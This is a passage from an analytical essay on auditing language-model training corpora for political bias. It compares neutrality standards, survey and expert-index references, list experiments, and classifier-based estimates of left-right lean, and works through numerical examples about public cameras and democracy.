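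In the camera example, the right balance depends on how many complaints fear kept out of print. Removing the ministry's 150 documents leaves 450 for the cameras and 300 against. If 100 complaints are missing, the corpus should still have more documents for the cameras than against, 450 to 400. If 200 are missing, it should have more against, 500 to 450. An auditor who can't tell which number is closer to the truth can say that the corpus has too little criticism of the cameras, but not how much to add.

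### Leaving politics out, or declaring a side

A builder could try to avoid taking sides by removing all political text, but someone would still have to decide what is political, and attitudes would survive in the text that remains. After the auditor deletes all 1,000 documents about the dispute, the corpus will still contain installation manuals, advertisements and crime reports in which cameras are just useful equipment. The deletion also leaves the model with less information. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about chatbots in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. Refusing to answer political questions is safe and treats all sides alike, they argue, but it could keep members of a minority from learning what their rights are.

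The opposite approach is to accept a viewpoint and declare it. Poibeau argues that there is no universal norm for de-biasing a model, so developers should choose filters to suit the use and publish all of them. This is the only standard every developer can meet. Publishing the filters also guards against a danger Poibeau mentions, that someone could use the same filters to insert an ideology.

However, labelling a bias doesn't remove its influence. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which biased models affected people's political decisions even when those people knew about the bias. A label helps more if users can switch to models with other leanings, but in 2025 Fisher and colleagues thought that most models leaned towards liberal views. Builders can also declare only the gaps they know about. The label "This corpus favours police cameras" would be true of the example, but readers wouldn't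 learn from it that a whole group of people is missing.

### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Every standard has a serious failure, which fits Fisher and colleagues' argument that nobody can fully achieve neutrality. By neutrality they mean not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They draw on Rawls and another political philosopher, Joseph Raz, who were both writing about what states should do. For Rawls, a neutral state does nothing intended to favour one "comprehensive doctrine", or overall view of what is right and good in life, over another.

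Part of the argument is that every midpoint is itself a position, so a government that adopts moderate views sides with the moderates. *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) gives a numerical example. One person wants the state to provide some good at level −4 and another wants it at level 6, so a state that provides 1 is equally far from both. If a third person wants exactly 1, the state now favours that person, and no other level is equally far from all three. Providing 1,000 would make the distances proportionally closer to equal, at 1,004, 994 and 999, but none of the three people would be happy.

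Doing nothing favours the stronger side. Iwasa repeats an example that Raz took from the philosopher Alan Montefiore, in which two children are quarrelling and both want their father's support. If he refuses to intervene, or helps both equally, the older and stronger child will win. He has been neutral in one sense, but the younger child won't value that neutrality.

Effects are the hardest to equalise. Dai and Xiao (2025) explain in *Embracing Contradiction* that Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and thought neutrality of effect was plainly impossible. Schools, for example, can't avoid influencing which views people grow up to hold. Fisher and colleagues add that nobody can reliably predict the consequences of an action or see into the mind of the person who chose it, so success would be hard to confirm anyway.

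They still describe eight ways developers can approximate neutrality, including refusing to answer, presenting all reasonable views and labelling biased output. In support, they quote Raz's remark in *The Morality of Freedom* that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". But Iwasa reads that book as an argument that a state can neither achieve nor even approximate neutrality between people's ideas of a good life. One reason is that whether an act is neutral depends on the baseline used to judge it, and Raz saw no rational grounds for preferring one baseline to another.

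I think both readings leave something useful for an auditor.

The degree of bias in a corpus can be measured only against a baseline, and measuring it doesn't settle which baseline to use. Support in the camera corpus is 60%, which matches public opinion exactly but is 20 percentage points above the 40% in reliable sources. Moving the corpus closer to the mix in reliable sources would move it away from public opinion.

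The argument is weaker in one respect for a corpus. An answer to a single question has to express some position, but a corpus can include the views of people who want −4, 1 and 6 without adopting any of them. The difficulty returns when someone decides how many documents to include for each view, because a model tends to reproduce what is common in its training data.

The point about inaction also applies to corpora. A builder who uses the web without adjusting it is in the father's position, because doing so favors the side that publishes most. Choosing Baidu Baike for its size could help the Chinese government in this way.

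Equal effects on opinion are even less attainable for a corpus than for an answer, because post-training, the user's question and everything else the user reads all come between a document and anyone's opinion. None of the seven standards requires equal effects, however. Each is a rule about what goes into the corpus or how it got there, and a builder can follow it without knowing what every reader will end up believing.

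### Maximum equal approval

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes letting the people who disagree judge whether an answer is fair. As many people as possible on each side should say the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who say so should be the same on every side. Stray calls this maximum equal approval.

Stray rejected the simpler idea that a neutral chatbot never changes anyone's mind. A developer could train a model to have no effect on how people intend to vote, but when people had good reasons to change their minds, the model would have to hide those reasons, or even lie, to keep their opinions from changing.

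To see how the rule works, suppose supporters and opponents of police cameras rate four answers:

| Answer | Approval among supporters | Approval among opponents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% |
| B | 68% | 66% |
| C | 50% | 50% |
| D | 45% | 75% |

C pleases both sides equally, but both prefer B, so the rule discards C. The remaining three answers form the Pareto frontier, so switching from one to another pleases one side more and the other less. B has the smallest gap of the three, which makes it the most neutral answer available. If the rule didn't discard answers like C, a dull answer that everyone disliked equally could win.

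Stray and colleagues tested the rule on 20 American disputes, including abortion, gun control and police funding. They had 7,434 people rate answers from several leading models without knowing which model had written them. An answer with one short paragraph for each side was rated best on 60% of the issues, and no other type of answer was best on more than 15%. Its average approval, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.68 among people on the conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among people on the liberal side. Answers that took only the rater's side scored about 0.75, so including the opposing side lowered approval surprisingly little.

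Abortion was an exception. Conservatives' approval was 26% lower for a balanced answer than for one that argued their own side, which Stray and colleagues attribute to disapproval of including the other side at all. One participant wrote that there were "not two sides" to school vouchers. The results are good evidence for giving each side equal space in short answers to questions with two familiar sides. They are weaker evidence for questions where people disagree over what the sides are, and for other countries, since everyone in the study lived in one country.

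Nobody can read a whole corpus the way they can read an answer, so people applying the rule to a corpus would have to judge a sample. If 5% of the documents about cameras came from people who had been watched, a random sample of 20 of those documents would contain none from those people about 36% of the time (0.95^20), and a reader might wrongly complain that the corpus left them out. The question also has to be about the selection as a whole, because a corpus can be fair even if every document in it is one-sided.

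Another option is to train several small models on different mixes of text and ask people to rate the models' answers. This is closer to what users will experience, but it costs more, and post-training could change the result. The auditor would also have to recruit people who had been under surveillance and treat them as one of the sides in the dispute. Stray's research proposal *Politically Neutral AI* (2025) covers views that "a significant number of people" hold, which might exclude this group's views. Where a law punishes complaints about the police, some of these people will not answer a stranger honestly.

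The effort could still be worthwhile, because people notice when someone leaves out their best argument. Stray and colleagues expect raters to reject weak or incomplete versions of their own side's case. A count of 600 documents for and 300 against can't show whether either case is weak or incomplete. Someone the police had followed for a year would probably see at once that all 300 opposing documents were about cost and data storage, and none described what it is like to be watched.

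### Should a corpus be neutral between democracy and autocracy?

Most of the standards above rely on free discussion, honest surveys or the idea that each person counts equally, all of which are closely tied to democracy. This makes it much harder for people to agree on how to debate democracy than on how to debate police cameras.

The case for neutrality is still serious. Many people live under governments that hold no competitive elections, and some support those governments. A model trained only on those governments' critics would be bad at explaining that support. It might also get facts wrong where such a government has a good record, such as on economic growth or public order. Stray and colleagues cite John Stuart Mill's advice to engage with opposing views in their most plausible and persuasive form. They also warn that a faction excluded from democratic debate is likely to attack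 democracy itself.

The case against neutrality starts from the fact that anyone who tries to compare all views fairly has already rejected the idea that a government should decide which views people may publish. Iwasa quotes the legal scholar Michael Perry, who argued that neutral politics is one conception of politics competing with others, such as theocratic and Stalinist ones, and that there is no neutral justification for preferring it.

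Treating all published text equally would also favor governments that censor. Suppose one country allows both sides to publish and produces 500 documents for democracy and 500 against, while another allows only arguments against and produces 1,000. The combined corpus has three times as many documents against democracy as for it, 1,500 to 500, because the second government silenced one side.

Some researchers openly decline to be neutral about these values. Yang and Roberts described democratic ideas as "normatively desirable but discouraged in China". In a test of how chatbots handle political questions, Fisher and colleagues decided that the best response to statements based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights was a direct answer, without balancing. GPT-4o answered directly 64.6% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually presented several viewpoints. The Declaration includes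 a right to genuine elections and protection against arbitrary interference with privacy, so anyone who treats it as settled has taken a position on both democracy and surveillance.

The case for neutrality mainly concerns which arguments the corpus contains, while the case against mainly concerns how the auditor collects and weighs them. An auditor can include the best arguments for one-party rule, along with accurate accounts of what such governments have achieved, and still refuse to count a thousand copies of a scripted editorial as a thousand independent opinions. That seems to be the most defensible policy, but it isn't neutral between the two systems, because someone who believes the state should guide public debate will object to the refusal.

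Fisher and colleagues mention a more modest form of neutrality that might fit. The builder justifies the rules without claiming that one way of life is better than another, and admits that the rules rest on particular values, such as tolerance. The builder could honestly write in the documentation, "We discount coerced text because we value free discussion."

### Choosing by use, and choosing first

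The right standard depends on what the model is for. Poibeau recommends different filters for different classes of application, such as an automatic content filter, a professional writing tool and a public chatbot. The same reasoning applies to standards:

- A program that predicts survey answers should match public opinion, even where propaganda has shaped it, because its job is to predict what people will say.
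- An encyclopedia assistant has good reason to follow due weight.
- A researcher studying censorship needs the best available estimate of the uncensored text.
- A spelling checker may manage without political text.
- A political party's drafting tool can declare its viewpoint.

A general chatbot is the hardest case because people will ask it for facts, arguments and advice. A reasonable starting point is to give the main positions equal space on questions of value, give each position due weight on questions of fact, and check that nobody excluded a perspective in advance. Many documents mix facts and values, so the auditor will sometimes have to apply both rules to the same page.

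The auditor should write down the chosen standard before measuring anything. The camera corpus meets the public opinion standard but not the equal space standard, so a builder who sees the results first can pick the one it meets, and a critic can pick the one it fails.

The written standard also has to specify what the auditor will count, such as documents or words. If the 600 favourable documents average 300 words and the 300 opposing ones average 900, supporters have twice as many documents, but opponents have 270,000 words to the supporters' 180,000. The standard should also apply to each topic separately. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 43 models with American politicians, judges and voters and found that models which looked moderate overall often held strongly partisan positions that cancelled out across topics. A corpus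 could likewise look balanced on "surveillance" overall while favouring cameras by two to one and opposing phone tapping by two to one.

Dai and Xiao suggest keeping several conflicting measures rather than choosing one, setting a tolerance for each and recording whose values it reflects. An auditor could use one main standard to decide whether the corpus passes, and also report results for one or two others. Readers who prefer one of those can then see how the corpus does by it.

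A builder of a general chatbot could state its standard for the camera corpus specifically enough for critics to dispute each part: "Supporters, opponents and people who have been watched should each have 28% to 38% of the words that argue a position. We label government-funded text and exclude it from the count. We chose equal space because our users want to understand the dispute, and we also report how much the corpus differs from public opinion."

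## Choosing what to compare the corpus with

A builder who reports how far a corpus differs from public opinion needs a survey to compare it with, and the choice of survey will affect the result. Other standards of neutrality need other references. To estimate what people would have written without censorship, a builder can look for text on the same subjects from a place with less censorship. Claims about how governments behave can be compared with indices in which experts score countries.

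A count can show a slant only when it is compared with a reference. The camera corpus, for example, matched public opinion but was far from an equal split. Some tests appear to need no reference but still use one. If an auditor finds that "democracy" is closer to "chaos" than to "stability" in a set of word embeddings and calls this a slant, the auditor is using equal distance as the reference.

### What people tell interviewers

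Most people in most countries say they want democracy. Nira Data interviewed more than 94,000 people in 98 countries in March and April 2026 for the Democracy Perception Index, and more than two thirds said it was very important to have democracy in their country (Democracy Without Borders, *Survey*, 2026). Across 38 African countries, an average of 74% support choosing leaders through regular, open and honest elections, though this support has weakened over the past decade (Afrobarometer, *Africans want elections but don’t trust electoral management bodies*, 2026). In Latin America, 65% of people think democracy is better than any other form of government, up six points since 2023 (Americas Quarterly, 2026).

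China is no exception. In 2018 the World Values Survey (2023), a long-running academic project, asked 3,036 people there to rate the importance of democracy from 1 to 10, and about 83% answered 8 or higher. (The online catalogue of the project's data gives raw counts of the people interviewed, not weighted estimates for whole countries.)

An auditor can't treat these numbers as measuring the same thing. A person can call democracy important without wanting competitive elections, or want elections without thinking democracy better than every alternative. Pew Research Center's *Americans are more dissatisfied with how their democracy is working* (2026), which draws on interviews with 19,715 people in 16 countries, reports satisfaction, and someone who is dissatisfied may still care about democracy a great deal.

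The answers also depend on what people think "democracy" means. Chapman, Hanson and colleagues found in *Under the Veil of Democracy* that people who define democracy by elections and civil liberties express more support for it. When Nira Data asked about democracy's main purpose, improving living standards and well-being was the top answer in 62% of countries, and freely choosing the government was the top answer in 10%. In the 2025 edition of the *Democracy Perception Index*, by Nira Data and the Alliance of Democracies Foundation, living standards came top in 52%.

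*People Consistently View Elections and Civil Liberties as Key Components of Democracy*, by Chu, Williamson and Yeung, got very different results by changing the task. In the study, 6,150 people in the United States, Italy, Egypt, India, Thailand and Japan saw pairs of invented countries and picked the more democratic one in each pair. Each country had nine randomly chosen features, such as whether it held free elections, how equal rich and poor were, and whether people obeyed the government. Free and fair elections, compared with none, raised a country's chance of being picked by 17 percentage points. Strong civil liberties raised it by 16 points, equal rights for men and women by 14, and relative equality between rich and poor by 10, while obedience to the government made little difference.

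Both results can be true, since people may recognise a democracy by its elections and still want it mainly for better living standards. An auditor should compare the answers about purpose with text on what democracy is good for, and Chu and colleagues' results with text on which countries count as democracies.

The format of a question matters too. In the World Values Survey, half of the Chinese respondents gave "people obey their rulers" a score of 7 or more out of 10 as an essential characteristic of democracy, and 19.9% gave it 10. People who rate features one at a time can call all of them essential, whereas Chu and colleagues made their respondents choose between features. But Chu and colleagues didn't survey China, so the Chinese answers may also reflect a real difference of opinion. That 19.9% shouldn't be compared with the 58.4% of Americans who gave a 10 in the World Values Survey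 (2024), because the Americans were rating a different feature, free elections.

The big surveys on freedom mostly ask about freedom from the state. Pew Research Center's *Free Expression Seen as Important Globally* (2025) reports that a median of 61% across 35 countries said it was very important that the media can report the news without government censorship, including about four in ten in India and 89% in Greece. *Demand for civic space holds strong across Africa* (Okello, Appiah and Asunka, 2026) reports that 65% of people across 38 African countries think the media should be free to publish any views without government control. Neither question measures concern about private control of the media, such as one rich family owning all the newspapers.

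Survey results on surveillance depend a lot on whether the question mentions limits. Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel (2021), in *Between security and convenience*, studied attitudes to facial recognition in four countries, using online samples that resembled the internet-connected population. Freie Universität Berlin's *The End of Anonymity?* gives the acceptance rates as 67% in China, 47% in the United States and 38% in Germany. Ipsos' *Global citizens OK with government use of AI and facial recognition*, a 2019 poll in 26 countries, offered unlimited government use and a total ban as separate answers. Unlimited use had the support of 32% in India and 10% in Japan, while no country had more than about a quarter in favour of a ban. A yes-or-no question would arbitrarily split the large group in between. These figures are old for a technology that has changed so much. Jungherr (2026), in *International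 Public Opinion on Government Use of Data-Driven Capabilities*, describes a newer survey of 9,000 people in nine countries that covers AI in policing.

### Whose opinion counts as representative

The World Values Survey also asked whether a government should have the right to keep people under video surveillance in public areas. In China in 2018, 82% said it definitely or probably should. In the United States in 2017, 66% did. Suppose an auditor wants 1,000 documents for and against public cameras to match these answers, leaving out people who gave none:

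| Population | Documents for | Documents against |
|---|---|---|
| China | 823 | 177 |
| United States | 670 | 330 |
| Both, each country counting equally | 746 | 254 |
| Both, each person counting equally | about 790 | about 210 |

A corpus with 700 documents in favour has too little support for cameras by Chinese opinion and slightly too much by American opinion.

Published international averages already reflect this choice. Okello and colleagues weight all countries equally, so Mauritius, with about 1.3 million people, counts as much as Nigeria, with more than 200 million. Support for the freedom to join any organisation is 88% in Mauritius and 41% in Nigeria. Weighting the two countries equally gives an average of 64.5%, while weighting them by population gives about 41%.

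### When honest answers are risky

Someone who fears punishment for criticising the government may tell an interviewer that they support it. Political scientists call this preference falsification. A list experiment is a survey method that lets people keep their own answer hidden.

Suppose researchers randomly divide 2,000 people into two equal groups. They show the first group three harmless statements, such as "I am a sports fan", and ask only how many each person agrees with. The second group gets the same question about the same three statements plus "I support the country's leader". If the average count is 1.4 in the first group and 2.1 in the second, the difference of 0.7 means that about 70% agree with the extra statement. The researchers don't learn what any one person thinks, unless that person agrees with all four statements or none. To make those answers rare, they pick harmless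 statements that few people would all accept or all reject.

About 2,000 people in China answered both kinds of question online in June 2020, and about 2,000 others did so that November. In June, 94% said directly that they supported Xi Jinping's leadership, but the list experiments gave estimates of between 65% and 70%. Between 85% and 89% agreed directly that China's system of government is best, compared with just over 50% in the list experiments. When asked directly, only 8% of those unwilling to protest said fear was the reason, but the list experiments suggested that nearly 40% of all respondents avoid protests because they fear repression. Even the lower support figures may be too high, since people worried about online surveillance may not have trusted the list format either.

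Other list experiments give smaller gaps. One in Russia put support for Vladimir Putin at about 80%, compared with 87% in direct answers, and a review of 21 studies found that people overstated support for authoritarian governments by 14 points on average. In China, face-to-face interviews in 2012–13 showed only 4 points more distrust of the central government under the list format. Interviewers have noticed people counting statements on their fingers, which can reveal the answers the list is meant to hide, so the method may have failed there, or fear may have grown since.

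List experiments are also imprecise. With 1,000 people per group and a standard deviation of 0.9 in their counts, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, compared with about 2 for a direct question to all 2,000.

These results could substantially change the table of camera documents. If Chinese respondents overstated their support for cameras by 14 points, the true share would be about 68%, almost the same as in the United States. If they overstated it by 28 points, it would be 54%, and China would be the more sceptical country. These figures are only illustrative, because the corrections come from questions about leaders and governments, and people may be more honest about cameras. But an auditor who takes the 82% at face value is assuming that respondents did not overstate their support at all.

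Subtracting the same number from every group's reported support wouldn't work either. When asked directly, members of China's ethnic minorities expressed more support for Xi than the Han majority did, but in the list experiments the Han were about 20 points more supportive. Minorities, who had more to fear, had apparently hidden their views more, so a flat correction would leave the groups in the wrong order.

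An auditor who can't find a list experiment can at least check the survey for signs that respondents were afraid to speak freely. Okello and colleagues report that 64% of people in Liberia feel completely free to say what they think, compared with 7% in Congo-Brazzaville. Direct answers from Liberia therefore deserve more trust than those from Congo-Brazzaville.

Even a perfect list experiment would measure only what people privately think, including any opinions that censorship has shaped. An auditor comparing the corpus with public opinion can accept those opinions, but one estimating what uncensored text would look like needs a different reference.

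### Freer text on the same subjects

A practical advantage of using another corpus is that an auditor can run the same test on both and compare the results, which is impossible with a survey percentage and a set of word embeddings. For a fair comparison, the freer corpus should match the other in language, subjects, period and kind of writing, such as news with news. Its authors should also be able to publish what the other corpus's authors can't.

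Even a close match will differ in more than censorship. Chinese Wikipedia is the natural comparison for Baidu Baike, but it is smaller, has lost many of its mainland readers, and doesn't review articles before publication. Baidu Baike does, and its review might make articles more uniform even if the reviewers had no political instructions. So when Yang and Roberts compare the two encyclopedias, they measure the combined effect of censorship and these other differences.

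Who wrote the text may matter a great deal. In 24 of the 35 countries in its survey, Pew Research Center found that people with more education were more likely to call press freedom very important. In South Korea, 65% of people with more education said this, compared with 40% of people with less. If graduates write most of one encyclopedia and a broader public writes the other, the text could show a similar difference even without censorship. Writers abroad may also have left because they disliked the government, which would make their text freer but not typical.

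Auditors can get a rough idea of these other influences by running the same test on a subject that no government cares about. Suppose 70% of the sentences about police cameras are favourable in the corpus under audit and 40% in the freer one, a gap of 30 points. The shares for washing machines are 60% and 50%, perhaps because the audited corpus contains more advertising. Subtracting this 10-point gap from the first leaves 20 points that may have a political cause. The subtraction assumes that advertising affects text about cameras as much as text about washing machines, so it's better to try several everyday subjects and see how much the result changes. Differences in corpus size are easier to handle, because an auditor can draw equal samples from both.

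The freer corpus can also be biased. Suppose 70% of the sentences in the audited corpus are favourable, compared with 40% in the freer one. Under an equal-space standard, which requires 50%, the audited corpus is 20 points too high and the freer one is 10 points too low. Comparing the two shows only that they are 30 points apart, so the auditor still has to check each against the standard.

### Scores from experts

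V-Dem (2026), short for Varieties of Democracy, is a research project with several hundred indicators of how countries are governed, including how far each government censors the media. Researchers and other specialists on a country score most of the indicators, because many features of democracy are hard to observe. Anyone can look up whether a legislature has the legal right to investigate the government, but it takes judgement to say how far it does so in practice. Several experts score each country to limit the influence of any one person's opinion, and V-Dem combines the scores into indices that run from 0 to 1. Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for journalists, publishes an index for press freedom alone.

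These scores describe countries, so an auditor can use them to check how a corpus describes those countries. If the corpus presents one country's press as much freer than another's and the experts say the reverse, the auditor has a specific claim to investigate. The scores can also help an auditor decide which surveys to distrust, which country's text to use as the freer corpus and, later, whether models treat governments differently where the press is less free. A country's score of 0.6 for democracy doesn't mean that 60% of documents should be favorable to democracy.

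However, whoever builds an index has to decide what democracy consists of and how much each part counts. Suppose country P scores 0.9 for elections, 0.4 for participation and 0.3 for equality, and country Q scores 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. With equal weights, Q is more democratic, at 0.67 to P's 0.53. If elections count for 70% and the other two for 15% each, the same scores make P more democratic, at 0.74 to 0.58. The ranking depends on the weights, as it does in Gallie's bowling game, but an index makes one ranking official.

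V-Dem deals with this by publishing five indices, each for a different definition of democracy. International IDEA's *Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology* (2026) uses 155 indicators for 174 countries and gives no single democracy score. Both make the choice of definition visible, but an auditor who picks one index is still choosing a definition. The University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies* (2026) explains that the Liberal Democracy Index covers electoral and liberal aspects. Someone who judges a democracy by how well it serves the people will think the index measures the wrong thing.

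Democracy Without Borders (2026) reports V-Dem's estimate that 74% of the world's people live in autocracies, including the people of India and China. Yet people in China were among those who gave their own country's democratic life high scores in the Democracy Perception Index. The index's publishers warn that such answers may reflect state-controlled information, and fear could also raise the scores. Chu and colleagues' experiment gives the experts' conception of democracy some support, because people in Egypt and Thailand also judged how democratic countries are mainly by elections and civil liberties. That conception is therefore not confined to Western academics, although wide agreement on it wouldn't make it neutral.

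Experts' errors can also change over time, and V-Dem's *Methodology v16* refers readers to further research on this problem. If experts everywhere became more pessimistic, scores could fall in countries where conditions had not changed.

### Using at least two references

Since each kind of reference can mislead, an auditor should use at least two that are likely to be wrong for different reasons:

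1. Choose a reference that fits the written standard. For a survey, record the population, the date and the exact question. For a corpus, record who wrote it, when, and under what restrictions.
2. Add a reference with a different main flaw. Two direct surveys in a country where criticism is dangerous don't count as two, because fear affects both.
3. Measure the corpus against each reference separately for each topic.
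4. Report every difference with its direction and margin of error, and name the flaw most likely to have caused it.

Suppose an auditor samples 1,000 documents that argue for or against public cameras and finds 700 in favour. Compared with American opinion, the corpus is 3 points too favourable, which is within the margin of error. Compared with direct answers in China, it is 12 points too unfavourable, though preference falsification could account for all of that. Compared with a freer corpus in which 55% of such documents are in favour, it is 15 points too favourable, though part of that gap may come from who the authors are. The auditor should publish all three differences separately, because their average of 2 points would make the corpus look almost neutral.

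## Measuring how the included text leans

To count how many of 1,000 documents favour public cameras, a person or program has to read and judge each one. For a full corpus, an auditor usually draws a random sample and has a language model label the documents in it. An association test compares how close a word such as "democracy" is to favourable and to unfavourable words, without judging individual documents.

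### Sampling and classifying documents

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) estimated how much of several public corpora leans left or right. The April 2026 version covers Dolma and Dolmino (used to train the open OLMo 2 models), RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) and The Pile (Pythia).

They drew 300,000 documents from Dolma and 200,000 each from Dolmino and RefinedWeb, using reservoir sampling. For Dolma, the program keeps the first 300,000 documents it reads. After that, it keeps the nth document with probability 300,000/n, and each one it keeps replaces a randomly chosen document from those already held. This gives every document the same chance of selection, even if the total number isn't known in advance.

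Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, then labelled each document left, neutral or right based on its language, position and framing. It labelled 4.2% of the Dolma sample left and 1.5% right, or about 2.75 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Across all the datasets, this ratio ranged from 2.3 to 12. The highest ratio came from a post-training set in which Llama labelled 2,863 documents left and 242 right.

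With a sample this large, the margin of error from chance is less than 0.1 percentage points. Wrong labels could skew the result far more, so Ceron and colleagues also did a count that didn't depend on Llama. They counted the documents from news outlets whose leaning was already known from human ratings of their articles. The Dolma sample had 2,624 documents from left-leaning outlets and 486 from right-leaning ones, more than five to one. But about 74% of the outlets on their list lean left, so they gave documents from right-leaning outlets more weight. The left-leaning share then came to 59.3%, or about three to two.

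The relevant ratio depends on the standard of neutrality. Under an equal-space standard, the raw five-to-one ratio matters because a model trains on the documents as they are. The weighted ratio shows whether the corpus takes more from left-leaning outlets than their number would suggest. Either way, these outlets supplied only about 1% of the sample.

### From labels to stances

A left or right label doesn't show what a document supports. Ceron and colleagues therefore also had Llama judge whether documents supported or opposed eight policies, such as a larger welfare state or tighter limits on migration. For each policy they calculated a stance score:

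(S − O) / (S + O)

The score is (S − O)/(S + O), where S is the number of supporting documents and O the number of opposing ones. Neutral documents are not counted. The score runs from −1, where every document with a position opposes the policy, to +1, where every one supports it. Among the Dolma documents analysed this way, 32% supported a larger welfare state and 4% opposed it, so the score is (32 − 4)/(32 + 4), or about 0.78. A corpus with three supporting documents and one opposing one scores 0.5, and so does a corpus with 3,000 and 1,000, though the second gives a model far more text on the subject to learn from.

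They also asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, scored the answers on the same policies, and compared these scores with those of the corpora. The average correlation was 0.87, where 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly.

This is limited evidence because each correlation uses only eight policies. For a single model and corpus, a correlation of 0.87 from eight points has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 0.98. The corpora also barely differ by this measure. Dolma and The Pile correlate at 0.99, so a model trained on one would match the other almost as well. The result is consistent with models picking up stances from their corpora, but showing that the text caused those stances would require an experiment.

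Foreign policy was an exception that auditors can learn from. The models supported an open foreign policy, while the pre-training documents did not. But the two measurements used the same policy name for different subjects. Ceron and colleagues found that the statements put to the models were mostly about the European Union, while the documents were about the Middle East, Russia's war in Ukraine and detention at Guantánamo.

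### How many of the labels are wrong

Ceron and colleagues tested Llama on 4,434 American news articles that people had already labelled. The article counts and Llama's scores are enough to work out its most important error rate, which is how often it labelled a neutral article left:

1. Llama recognised 80% of the 2,659 neutral articles, so it mislabelled about 532.
2. It recognised 66% of the 627 right-leaning articles, or about 414. Since 72% of its "right" labels were correct, it gave about 575 of them, 161 wrongly.
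3. Even if all 161 wrong "right" labels went to neutral articles, the other 371 mislabelled neutral articles must have got the label "left".

That is 14% of the neutral articles. A similar calculation from the "left" labels puts the figure at no more than about 15%.

This can't also be Llama's error rate on Dolma. A corpus with no political text at all would then appear to be 14% left-leaning, and Llama labelled only 4.2% of Dolma left. The standard correction for classifier errors makes the conflict plain. Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) use it in *AuAu*, a test for authoritarian tendencies in language models:

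true share = (measured share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

If a classifier labels 35% of documents as left, detects 60% of the left documents and mislabels 10% of the others as left, the true share of left documents is (35 − 10)/(60 − 10), or 50%. For Dolma, the error rates from news articles give a share of (4.2 − 14)/(66 − 14), or about −19%. A share can't be negative, so the error rates from news don't apply to Dolma.

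The likely reason is that the neutral documents in these corpora are so different from neutral news articles. They are mostly things like casual conversation, programming help and medical research, which few people would mistake for politics. A neutral news article may well be about an election or a tax bill, and could easily look partisan. Llama's error rate on Dolma must therefore be much lower than 14%, but we can't use the news test to work out how much lower.

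Small differences in how often Llama wrongly labels neutral documents as left-leaning greatly change the estimate of how much of Dolma leans left. Suppose that 5% of Dolma's neutral documents are as hard to label as news, and that Llama wrongly labels 0.5% of the other neutral documents as left-leaning. The combined error rate would be 1.2%, and the true left-leaning share would be about 4.7%. If 20% are as hard to label as news and the error rate for the others is 1%, the combined rate would be 3.6% and the true share would be about 1%. Both sets of assumptions seem possible to me.

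The errors could also distort the left-to-right ratio. Llama mislabelled neutral news articles as left 2.3 to 3.3 times as often as it mislabelled them as right. Dolma's ratio of 2.75 is within that range, so mistakes on neutral documents could in principle account for the entire imbalance.

Errors in Llama's labels probably don't explain the left lean. The outlet count, which doesn't use those labels, leans the same way. So does a later version of the paper, which replaces Llama with two newer models and Dolma with its successor. Its ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning text range from about 1.7 to 6.3, with 1.77 for the new Dolma. On news articles, the new models caught 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so they may undercount the left. The finding that these corpora contain more left-leaning than right-leaning text looks fairly solid, but the size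 of the difference is much less certain.

Stance scores can also change with the classifier. The later version uses a different model to judge stances in the older Dolma, and the score for a larger welfare state is 0.53 instead of 0.78.

### Labelling a sample by hand

The best way to find a classifier's error rate on a corpus is to have people label documents from that corpus. The later version does this in part, testing its classifier on 81 left-leaning and 64 right-leaning documents from Dolma. The classifier did well, correctly identifying 81% of the left-leaning documents and 89% of the right-leaning ones. But the test included no neutral documents, so it can't show how often the classifier wrongly labels them as political.

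A simple random sample would waste most of the labellers' time, since only about 42 of every 1,000 Dolma documents have the label "left". It is better to sample separately from the documents that the classifier labelled left, neutral and right, and then weight the results by the size of each group. Suppose people read 300 documents from each:

| Classifier's label | Share of corpus | Really left, by hand | Contribution to the left share |
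|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4.2% | 180 of 300 | 2.5 points |
| Neutral | 94.3% | 3 of 300 | 0.9 points |
| Right | 1.5% | 15 of 300 | 0.1 points |

The estimate is about 3.5%. It is uncertain mainly because the rate for the neutral group, which makes up more than nine-tenths of the corpus, is based on only three documents. The true rate in that group could plausibly be from 0.2% to 2.9%, and that uncertainty alone means the total could be from 2.8% to 5.3%. Reading 3,000 neutral documents and finding 30 would narrow the range for the total to between 3.2% and 3.9%. So labellers should spend most of their time reading documents the classifier labelled neutral. They shouldn't see the classifier's labels, which could influence their own.

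Checking a few dozen labels by hand and trusting a language model with the rest saves time, but it is risky. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the risk was over 65% for some set-ups when the task was to classify ideology.

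The rate of false findings was around 10% with 100 human labels alone, but rose to 30–40% when machine labels were added without a statistical correction. But a sample of 100 misses many real differences, and corrections that reduce false findings also make analysts miss more of them. An auditor who wants to detect a small lean therefore needs many human labels.

### Why left and right are the wrong axis

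Even a perfect left-right classifier would miss most of what an auditor needs to know about how a corpus treats democracy, freedom and surveillance. None of the eight policies concerns how a country chooses its government, so a corpus could be balanced on all eight and still be full of arguments against elections. Communist and fascist governments are usually placed at opposite ends of the left-right line, yet both have abolished competitive elections.

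Surveillance comes under the "Law and Order" policy, which the later version describes as "policing, criminal justice, public safety, surveillance". Supporting this policy counts as right-wing, but many people on the right distrust government monitoring, and a left-wing government may rely on it.

In the April version, the classifier scored 53% on Law and Order, its lowest score among the eight policies, compared with 83% on migration. Always answering "neutral" would have scored 30%. Only 34 of the test documents took a position on Law and Order, so the 53% is imprecise. The models' own answers on Law and Order showed hardly any stance in either direction.

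One possible explanation is that opposite leans within the category cancel out, such as support for longer prison sentences and opposition to phone tapping.

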